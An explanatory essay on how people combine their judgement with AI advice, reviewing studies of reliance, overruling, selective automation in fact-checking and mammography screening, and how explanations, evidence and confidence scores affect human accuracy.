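Suppose a manager persuades this person to accept more advice, without making them any better at judging it. In the worked example, their accuracy then peaks when they follow about 93% of right advice and 85% of wrong advice. This raises it from 75.4% to 80.4%, barely more than the AI's own. To match the tree's 82.6% without a bias toward accepting or rejecting advice, they would have to pick the right side in 70% of disagreements, which takes a d′ of about 1.05. Persuasion can bring a reluctant person up to the machine's level, but to clearly outperform the machine, they must get better at telling right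 advice from wrong.

Which fault matters more depends on the dataset. On hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people were near chance, so they would have gained a great deal just by accepting more advice. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people already had no leaning toward accepting or rejecting advice. They could have matched the tree only by getting much better at telling good advice from bad. In 37 of 41 comparisons, the model correctly predicted whether the tree or the advised person would do better.

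Another way to separate the faults is to count the correct answers lost to each. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) define reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer. They compare the person with two hypothetical choosers. The first is ideal, and sees the case and both answers and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The second is equally perceptive but must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did.

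The gap between the two choosers is the *reliance loss*, the cost of following the AI too often or too seldom. The gap between the second chooser and the person is the *discrimination loss*, the cost of following it on the wrong cases. Applied to the four invented radiologists, whose classifier was right on 60 of 100 disputed films, the method gives:

| | Followed classifier | Correct | Best possible at that rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
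|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist A | 60 | 88 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Radiologist B | 60 | 52 | 100 | 0 | 48 |
| Radiologist C | 48 | 88 | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Radiologist D | 100 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

A and C make the same number of mistakes but need opposite help. C followed the classifier only when it was right and should follow it more often. A follows it exactly as often as the ideal chooser would, so advice to trust it more or less would do A no good. The same goes for B, whose problem is just much worse. (The table assumes that a perceptive enough reader could settle every film. Real films may not hold that much information, in which case part of the apparent loss is unavoidable.)

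A person can follow the AI too seldom overall and also follow it on the wrong occasions. This can explain two experimental findings that seem to conflict. When a pair does worse than the AI alone, the result suggests that the person followed the AI too little, yet researchers who count errors case by case often find that most of the damage came from accepting wrong advice.

In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and found that people did follow the AI slightly more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but correcting that would have improved their results very little. Nearly all of their shortfall from the ideal came from following the AI on the wrong questions,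 which a warning to be more sceptical would not have fixed.

In a second experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI performed so much better than people that even the ideal chooser would barely have beaten it. No advice design could therefore have produced much synergy. Telling people the AI's accuracy still helped them more than highlighting the words behind its answer, because it reduced their discrimination loss.

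### Judging first

The direct evidence does not show that making people commit to their own answer first protects them from any pull towards the machine's answer. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether offenders would be rearrested. Some saw a risk tool's prediction from the start, while others made their own prediction before seeing the tool's and could then revise it. Guo and colleagues report that the two groups did not clearly differ in accuracy, false positives or false negatives.

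One possible reason is that someone who has already written down an answer, such as "no rearrest", can use it to question wrong advice, but may also defend it when the advice is right. In the datasets used for the tree, people who had answered first held firmly to their answers.

The benefit of having the person judge first is more certain when someone or something else settles the disagreement. The tree and the formulas that weigh two answers by confidence need a human answer that the machine has not influenced, so the person has to give it before seeing the advice.

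### Asking for a second opinion

A clinic could also keep the first person in charge but show them a colleague's view alongside the AI's. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested this in *Does More Advice Help?*, using three experiments in which people who could see an AI's recommendation judged whether film reviews were positive or negative.

In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants also saw another person's opinion on every review. They accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct answers, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer and felt more confident about the answers they got right. Both shifts were larger when the second opinion contradicted the AI more often.

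In a second experiment, with 516 people, the results depended on what the second opinion said and were similar whether it supposedly came from a person or from another AI. In signal detection terms, second opinions shifted people's response bias without improving their discrimination. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because second opinions often contradicted the AI on reviews it had judged correctly, which gave people a reason to drop a right answer.

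In the third experiment, some of the 336 participants could request a second opinion. Across all participants, the pattern stayed much the same, except that the option did not slow decisions. Lu and colleagues then compared people who had asked at least once with similar people who had no such option. Those who asked accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes without rejecting more of its correct answers, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. Because these people chose to ask, some of the difference may reflect who they were. The result is still a reason to offer second opinions on request rather than attach one to every case.

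The second person in the tree decides the case, whereas a second opinion only gives the first person one more piece of advice to judge. If the first person cannot tell good advice from bad, more advice won't necessarily help.

### Loan officers who overruled selectively

In laboratory studies, people often judge unfamiliar material with little at stake, while field studies show what professionals do when overruling a machine has consequences. The question in each study is how well people choose which cases to overrule.

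*The Power of Disagreement*, by Hongchang Wang, Yingjie Zhang and Tian Lu, describes a field experiment in which loan evaluators decided on each application themselves, saw an algorithm's recommendation and then made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information evaluators had about the applicant and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. The final decisions were better than both the evaluators' initial decisions and the algorithm's recommendations.

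Tian Lu says in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and following it was usually sensible. The gains came from evaluators correcting specific mistakes in a fairly small number of cases rather than from a sceptical attitude, and too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators refused fewer applicants who would have repaid, without approving significantly more who went on to default. The experiment changed what evaluators could see, although the article describes loan officers as "encouraged" to be critical of the AI.

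Apparent inconsistencies in the algorithm's output made evaluators more likely to disagree with it, and more likely to be right when they did. For example, an algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while highlighting factors that mostly count in the applicant's favour. Differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions also led to disagreement, but this disagreement did not improve decisions.

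According to *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, Tian Lu's overview of this research, seeing the machine's rationale reduced the benefit of working together when evaluators had limited information and increased it when they had rich information. Evaluators with little information may have no way to check a rationale. A related study by Zhang and Tian Lu similarly found that evaluators lowered the default rate below the machine's own only when they had both extensive information and an explanation.

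### Child-welfare screeners and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a test that researchers could not ethically have set up. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, it marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

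The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs. Database queries sometimes returned zero for events that had happened, so the tool gave some families the wrong score, though most errors were small. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores that workers should have seen and checked whether the workers had followed the wrong ones.

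Workers did use the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it arrived, but afterwards they concentrated more on high-risk families. Yet they did not follow it blindly:

- Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest.
- They investigated cases that should have carried the mandatory mark at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.
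- They investigated 66% of all cases that the tool marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

People were less able to tell mistaken machine output from correct output in the last comparison than in the first two. Workers overruled the mandatory mark somewhat more often when it was mistaken, but still followed most of the mistaken marks. They were generally much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

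The "true" score in this study is only what the tool would have calculated without the fault, and a family with a high score may be in no danger. But investigators' later decisions support the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and for 15% of the others.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well mainly because they could still hear the caller's account and open the county's records themselves. Where the tool had read a zero, the worker could see the family's actual history. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The study could not test these explanations because every worker had the same access. It also leaves open whether people who start the job with the tool already in use would do as well. The tool displayed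 only a score, without its inputs. Showing the inputs might have exposed the fault sooner, or persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

### Judges who overruled at random

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies an American city where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime, and recommends release or detention. Judges often overruled it in both directions, with much worse results.

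A judge may overrule an algorithm because they prefer to release more people, which is a matter of policy, or because they think its prediction about a defendant is wrong. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm would release the 80% it scored as least risky. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would match it on this test, so a judge could beat it only by predicting better.

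Nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers therefore estimated the missing outcomes from the records of lenient judges, who released people that stricter judges would have detained. The results were similar across several versions of this estimate and different definitions of misconduct.

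On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to overrule. The successful judges overruled the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, so counting overrides would not have distinguished the two groups, as with radiologists A and B. Both groups overruled it for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They also had similar politics and years of experience, although the successful judges were less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

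The two groups of judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers trained a second algorithm to predict each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The successful judges did better than the algorithm's predictions of their decisions, so whatever they had noticed beyond the file was useful. The other judges did worse than the predictions of theirs, so what they added was mostly noise. In a survey, the successful judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race.

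The less successful judges also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state. After a different defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants, even though that arrest had almost no bearing on the next defendant's risk.

The hotline workers and the judges both had information beyond the machine's score. The workers could look up facts that the tool had got wrong, so they knew which way to correct the score. Much of the judges' extra information was their impression of the defendant, and they had no way to tell whether it predicted misconduct. The comparison is limited because De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a tool's faulty scores, while Angelova and colleagues studied an algorithm that was working as intended. People who are good at catching faulty inputs may still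 be poor at improving on a sound prediction.

Judges who follow recommendations more often may not reduce misconduct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, but misconduct hardly changed. Judges may follow a recommendation because it makes a decision safer for them rather than because they find it convincing. That would fit Albright's finding, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases.

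## Which cases should the machine decide, and which the person?

The judges could overrule the algorithm on any case, and most of them overruled it on the wrong ones. An organisation can instead decide in advance which cases the machine decides alone and which go to a person. To do that well, the organisation has to know on which cases people are more accurate than the machine.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out how to divide cases between the machine and the person, and tested their answer on fact-checking. Two of them had also worked on the radiology experiment, in which seeing an AI's predictions did not make radiologists more accurate on average.

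### Where to draw the line

Suppose an AI reads a statement and estimates the probability x that it is true. The AI is calibrated, so, for example, 70% of the statements it rates at 70% are true. If it decides alone, it marks the statement true when x is above 50% and is right with probability x. If x is below 50%, it marks the statement false and is right with probability 1 − x. Its accuracy is therefore the larger of x and 1 − x.

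The alternative is to show x to a person, who looks into the statement and decides. V(x) is the probability that this person gets it right. It depends on what people know, how hard they try and how they respond to the AI's figure, so nobody can derive it from theory. An organisation can measure it, though, by recording how often people are right at each value of x. It will then get the most decisions right by choosing the more accurate option at each value:

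automate if V(x) < max(x, 1 − x); otherwise ask a person

In the fact-checking experiment, V(0.5) was 0.62, so a person should decide the statements that the AI alone would get right half the time. V(0.81) was 0.79, slightly below the AI's own accuracy of 0.81, so the AI should decide statements at that level of accuracy.

If people reasoned perfectly, this rule would never favour automation. A perfect reasoner with nothing to add would copy the AI's answer, so V(x) could not fall below the AI's accuracy. Apart from saving time, automation helps only because people make mistakes in using the AI's output.

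### Five policies for checking facts

In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of which were true. With each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. GPT-4o was a leading model at the time and was used without internet access. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and were told after each answer whether the statement was true.

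The people were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. But they did better than the AI when its probability was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range.

Agarwal and colleagues used these data to predict the accuracy of several policies, then tested five on new participants that September. In two of the five, the AI decided the cases on which it was confident, and the figures below include those cases.

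| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases, people the rest | Only the average for the cases left to them | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything | One of three levels, from low to high | 73.2% | 72.5% |
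| People decide everything | Nothing from the AI about the statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the observed results. (The 73.5% is the result of the first stage, which had used that policy.) Letting the AI decide the confident cases and showing people its probability for the rest beat both the AI alone and people who decided everything with its help. It also cut average human time per statement from 45 seconds to 20.

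The predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. Someone who sees 70% should do equally well whether the AI rated every such statement at 70%, or half of them at 50% and half at 90%. This assumption let the researchers predict the results of untested policies. It was slightly wrong, probably because the statements the AI was confident about were also a little easier for people.

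The predictions could be badly wrong where the person and the machine draw on the same evidence. Among statements with the same truth value, the correlation between people's unaided answers and the AI's was at most 0.2. The answers of a radiologist and a classifier reading the same film are probably far more correlated, so a hospital would need to test the predictions before relying on them.

### Why the AI's view added so little

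When people decided every case, seeing the AI's probability raised their accuracy by 3.5 points. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest, seeing the probability raised accuracy by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The AI's probability gave people little information about the statements left to them. A rating of 95% is informative, but one of 45% or 60% is much less so, and V(x) was nearly flat across that middle range.

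Combining the two answers with a formula would not have helped much either. The best formula the researchers could fit to people's answers and the AI's probabilities was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% for dividing up the cases.

People could have done better by copying the AI on the cases where it was confident. They may have failed to do so because they distrusted the AI or because they overrated their own evidence. To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much people's answers changed with the strength of their own evidence when the AI's probability stayed the same, and how much they changed with the AI's probability when their own evidence stayed the same. They inferred the strength of people's own evidence from the same participants' answers to other statements, which they judged without seeing the AI's probability.

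These participants gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the AI a weight of 0.8 in the equation from the radiology experiment, where a perfect reasoner gives each a weight of 1. Suppose someone with those weights starts from even odds, finds evidence that favours "false" by 2.5 to 1, and sees that the AI favours "true" by 4 to 1. The correct probability that the statement is true is 62%, but this person arrives at 41% and marks it false. Correcting only the weight on their own evidence would raise their estimate to 55% and change the decision, while correcting only the weight on the AI would raise it to 48%, which is still too low to change it.

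Correcting overconfidence would add an estimated 1.7 points to people's accuracy, while correcting their neglect of the AI would add 0.1. Participants were also wrong on 29% of the statements they called certainly false, even though they learned the right answer after each one.

The radiologists had made the opposite mistake, giving the AI far too little weight. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a hypothesis, and they had not planned this part of the analysis. If it is right, telling amateurs how good the AI is will not help them much.

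### A stronger model leaves people less to add

In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements, and the best division of cases between it and people would raise that to 86.7%. People would decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and most of those would be near the edge of the range, where a person hardly improves on the AI. If people saw Sol's probability and decided every statement themselves, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

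For this estimate, the researchers reused the V(x) they had measured in 2024 and replaced GPT-4o's probabilities with Sol's, without running a new experiment with people. The estimate therefore applies to amateurs who spend less than a minute on a Wikipedia fact, and it treats every error as equally serious. A specialist who knew things that Sol could not find would have a higher V(x) and should decide more of the cases. The researchers also checked 20 of the statements that Sol had supposedly got wrong and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous on 12.

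In other work too, more of an AI's probabilities should move towards 0 or 1 as it improves, leaving fewer cases in the range where a person does better. How soon this happens in a given job depends on V(x) for that job, which someone has to measure.

### When a good machine makes people try less

Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was at 50%. They lost little accuracy by doing so, but the loss could be larger in other work.

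In 2022 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua reported an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants from their applications. Some had help from an AI that was right 85% of the time, some from one that was right 75% of the time, and some worked without AI. Dell'Acqua described recruiters with the better AI as "falling asleep at the wheel", because they spent less time and effort on each application and did not improve with practice.

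In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates that the recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. Collins argues that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time alone, so the employer should remove the recruiters from the task rather than try to make them more attentive.

The figures also don't quite fit Dell'Acqua's metaphor. Recruiters who had truly fallen asleep would have accepted every recommendation and scored 85%. The actual recruiters scored 74.4%, so they must have rejected the AI's advice on at least one application in ten, and been wrong more often than right when they did. They seem to have overruled the AI even though they were making less effort.

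Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear if the experiment were repeated. It was barely significant on the measure Dell'Acqua had chosen beforehand, which used confidence ratings. The recruiters also read different descriptions of the two AIs, one performing "very well" and the other "well", so the wording may have affected them as much as the AI's actual quality. Collins is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort.

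People's effort still matters where the law or their employer requires a person to decide. If getting more information from an AI reduces their effort enough, an organisation could get better decisions by giving them less of it, although the fact-checking data gave no reason to do so.

The business-school professor Gérard Cachon argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* that paying people to stay alert also gets harder as the machine improves. Suppose a careful check is worth a worker's effort only if it earns more than $1 on average, and the employer pays a bonus for each error caught. The bonus has to exceed $10 if the AI is wrong in one case in ten, and $100 if it is wrong in one in a hundred. Selective automation eases this problem, because people then check only the cases in which the machine is often wrong.

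### Learning to defer

Sorting cases by the classifier's confidence can miss differences in how accurately people judge them. Suppose a classifier is 80% sure about two films, only one of which has an earlier scan for comparison. If radiologists are right on 90% of films with an earlier scan and 70% of films without one, a radiologist should read the film with the earlier scan and the classifier should decide the other. A rule based on the classifier's confidence would treat the two films alike.

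Learning to defer is the machine-learning approach to this problem. A model learns from past cases both how to answer and when to pass a case to a person. Training penalizes it for its own mistakes when it answers and for the person's mistakes when it defers. Ideally, the model learns to defer whenever the person is more likely to be right, given everything recorded about the case. Since the model's answers on deferred cases aren't used, training can focus on the other cases, so the best model for a team may not be the one that is most accurate on its own.

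To train a system that divides cases between people and a machine, developers need records of how people decided many cases of each kind. Most versions also assume that people will be as accurate after the division as they were before. Agarwal and colleagues make this criticism of earlier research on "algorithmic triage", including work by Raghu and colleagues (2019) and by Mozannar and Sontag (2020). In their example, the triage approach uses people's accuracy when they saw nothing from the AI, and so predicts that people told a statement is probably false will be right 61% of the time. They were right 73% of the time, as V(x) had predicted.

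### The case for separate roles

In July 2025 the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol argued in an editorial that radiologists and AI should stop sharing the same task. Radiologists don't know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, Rajpurkar said in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), and so are "stuck between distrust and dependence". He and Topol propose three models:

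- *AI first.* The AI prepares the case, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- *Doctor first.* The radiologist makes the diagnosis, and the AI then drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- *Case allocation.* The AI handles some cases entirely, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could switch between models, using the AI-first model for chest X-rays overnight and the doctor-first model when teaching trainees. Case allocation is selective automation, and the fact-checking results support it. Rajpurkar and Topol's editorial makes an argument without testing it, and they call for pilot programmes to supply the evidence.

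### Sweden's MASAI trial

Breast screening offers the best evidence so far from real patients. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of mammogram reading. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which were roughly the top tenth.

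Radiologists could see the score from the start. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier mammograms, but radiologists were instructed to turn on the marks only after finishing their own reading.

With AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. They made 44% fewer readings, and false alarms did not increase significantly. Removing a second reader is unlikely to reveal more cancers, so the increase probably came from the AI's scores and marks. This counts against strictly separating the roles of radiologist and machine, because the AI's assistance seems to have helped, at least when the radiologist looked first.

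The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12% reduction, but the uncertainty range is from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers, only that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than the 20% the researchers had agreed to tolerate.

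Screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. The difference is mostly due to the 76 additional cancers radiologists found at screening in the AI group, since only 11 fewer were found afterwards. Some of the extra cancers might have turned up at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. However, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, which are the most likely to be harmless.

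Radiologists read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so it did not test whether a machine can decide alone. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing radiologists. It does support using a machine to decide how many people read each mammogram, which many Swedish regions have started to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

### Could the machine clear mammograms alone?

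The accuracy rule needs adjusting for screening. Only about six women in 1,000 have a cancer that screening finds, so a machine that cleared everyone would be right more than 99% of the time and useless. A programme has to weigh costs instead. It should let the machine clear a mammogram if

x × d × L < R + F

where x is the probability of cancer, d is the chance that radiologists would find it, L is the harm of finding it late, R is the cost of reading the mammogram, and F is the expected cost of recalling a healthy woman.

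*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports some of these quantities from PRAIM, a German study of about 462,000 women in which two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. Vara's software tagged 57% of the mammograms as normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software had rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alerted the radiologist.

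In screenings where at least one radiologist used the software, it tagged the mammograms of 154,891 women as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. Reading these mammograms was worthwhile only if finding one cancer early justified reading about 7,700 mammograms twice and recalling 94 women without cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged as normal, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls 15% lower.

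A careful reader might find more than the 20 cancers. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and 30 seconds on one without a tag or an alert. Radiologists reading without the software found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that it would have tagged normal, about one in 4,300. The numbers of cancers are small and the groups were not randomly assigned, but the difference between them is what we would expect if the tag made radiologists look less closely.

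The safety net worked more like MASAI's delayed marks, because radiologists saw its alerts after judging for themselves. They saw 2,233 alerts, changed their minds on 1,077, and so found 204 cancers. Nobody yet knows how many cancers were among the alerts they rejected. Overall, detection was 17.6% higher with AI, and recalls did not rise. This evidence is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used it for the mammograms tagged normal and switched to another program for the rest, and the researchers had to correct for that statistically. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara.

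The Spanish trial in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography* (2026) came closer to true case allocation. It put the mammograms of 31,301 women through ordinary double reading and, in parallel, through a process in which the AI cleared low-risk mammograms alone and two radiologists read the rest with its support. The AI process cut radiologists' work by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women, too many to meet the trial's standard.

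A mammogram that the AI clears cannot lead to a recall, so all the extra recalls, including the false alarms, came from mammograms that radiologists read with its support. The risk of letting the AI decide alone is that it will clear women who have cancer. In this trial, none of the women it cleared depended on its decision, because every mammogram also had an ordinary double reading. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study of past scans in which cutting human reading by about 70% would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

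## Should the machine show a verdict, a reason or the evidence?

Dividing the cases between people and machines leaves people with the hard ones. In the fact-checking experiment, seeing the AI's probability barely helped people with those cases. Designers could have the machine show a bare verdict, a written reason, a confidence score or only the evidence it found. A good display improves discrimination, but many displays change only response bias.

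### Reasons that persuade

Explanations are meant to help people notice a machine's mistakes by showing how it reached its answer. In 2021 Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the teams in that study also did worse when people saw the AI's answer and reasons before trying the problem themselves. However, Guo and colleagues' reanalysis showed that people's choice of when to follow the AI was a bigger problem than how often they followed it.

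Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried to make people think before they saw the AI's advice, for example by requiring a first answer. People then accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes, but they liked these designs less, so an employer who chooses software by user satisfaction may pick a design that lets more errors through. In the rearrest experiment, however, judging first made no clear difference. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites the Buçinca study as evidence that overreliance often reflects a reasonable trade-off between effort and benefit.

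Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) applied that trade-off to explanations. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes an earlier reading task in which people could check an AI's answer either by reading the passage themselves or by examining the AI's summary and explanation. Both took the same effort, so people accepted the answer without checking it. Vasconcelos argues that people engage with an explanation when it is simpler than the task.

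Moray's calculation for monitoring leads to the same conclusion, because an explanation can make a check easy enough to be worth doing. Suppose an AI reports that a 60-page lease forbids pets. The tenant can check this in ten seconds if the AI quotes the clause and gives the page number, but still has to read the lease if it offers three paragraphs of argument. This is consistent with the finding that the loan evaluators benefited from the machine's rationale when they had plenty of information about the applicant to check it against.

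### The same verdict with and without a reason

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports an experiment in which researchers at Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington had 228 evaluators screen real entries to a social-impact challenge run through MIT Solve. Evaluators worked without AI, with a language model's recommendation alone, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale. The researchers compared the evaluators' decisions with those of an independent expert panel.

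The recommendation alone improved decisions. Adding the rationale made evaluators follow the model more often but did not improve their decisions. They became especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, and so turned down more entries that the panel thought should advance. This pattern is consistent with a shift in response bias without better discrimination. The researchers attribute the pattern to rationales "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

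Wrong rejections matter more than wrong approvals when later judges review only the entries that pass. The panel's opinion is also an imperfect standard, because an entry that experts like may still fail in practice.

A language model's fluency may hide clues to its mistakes. Loan evaluators caught some of their algorithm's mistakes because the factors it highlighted did not fit its recommendation. A language model tends to write reasons that fit its verdict, so an evaluator looking for a mismatch would find none, even when the verdict is wrong. Wright notes that those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

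### Evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, studied which cases to give people and what to show them. Their raters judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini model were accurate. The researchers had reliable labels for 1,918 sentences. They built an AI that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted runs. The AI's answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of runs that agreed.

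The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of unaided raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct answers than the AI gave alone. This gain is slightly overstated because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best.

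They then showed different parts of the AI's output to nine separate groups of raters, while a tenth group worked unaided. The table covers the 280 uncertain sentences. It applies the formulas for discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) to how often individual raters reached the AI's verdict, whether or not they saw it:

| What raters saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | d′ | c |
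|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 39% | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 36% | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 59% | about 0.9 | about −0.7 |

Unaided raters match the AI only because both are often right, so the changes from the top row are what matter. Quotations improved discrimination. Adding the reasoning and the verdict made raters much readier to agree, but no better at telling right from wrong. (The 59% is an estimate. It assumes that this display left overall accuracy at the unaided level, because Jain and colleagues found no significant improvement.)

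An AI can reach a wrong verdict by misreading sound quotations. People who see only the quotations can still interpret them correctly, but those who also see the AI's argument may be misled by it. Jain and colleagues suggest that this may be why quotations did no harm even when the AI was wrong.

The other displays helped less:

- *Search results alone* made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong.
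- *Two opposing arguments from the AI*, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", made no significant difference either.
- *A bare verdict* helped when it was right. Raters did somewhat worse when it was wrong, but that could have been chance.
- *A verdict with a confidence score* also helped when it was right, but made raters significantly worse when it was wrong.

In a further round, raters who saw the quotations were 84.5% accurate by majority vote on the uncertain sentences, which brought the whole system to 91.3%. Some of that gain may come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. By a later round, unaided raters had improved individually from 75.1% to 82.7% across all the sentences, and dividing the work between them and the machine gave 90.3%. Quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full display with a confidence score now made raters less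 accurate than unaided raters.

Evidence also helps only if people use it. Kornowicz's *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* tested a system that gives arguments for and against each hypothesis instead of a recommendation. Decisions did not improve significantly, and people engaged little with the evidence. A list of pros and cons may just give the reader more to weigh, whereas finding relevant quotations saves a fact-checker a search.

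*Do AI-Generated Assessments Affect Social Impact Scoring by Human Evaluators?* (Banal-Estañol et al., 2026) is a registered trial that compares evidence and argument more directly. Assessors score a proposal, read AI text containing either evidence only or mainly argument, and may then revise their score.

### What a calibrated confidence score does

As in the fact-checking experiment, a confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the machine is right. To measure calibration error, researchers group predictions with similar scores and average the gap between score and outcome:

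calibration error = Σ (share of predictions in the group) × |actual frequency − average score|

If a model assigns a probability of 90% to half of its forecasts and 80% of those come true, and assigns 60% to the other half and 60% of those come true, the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0, or 0.05.

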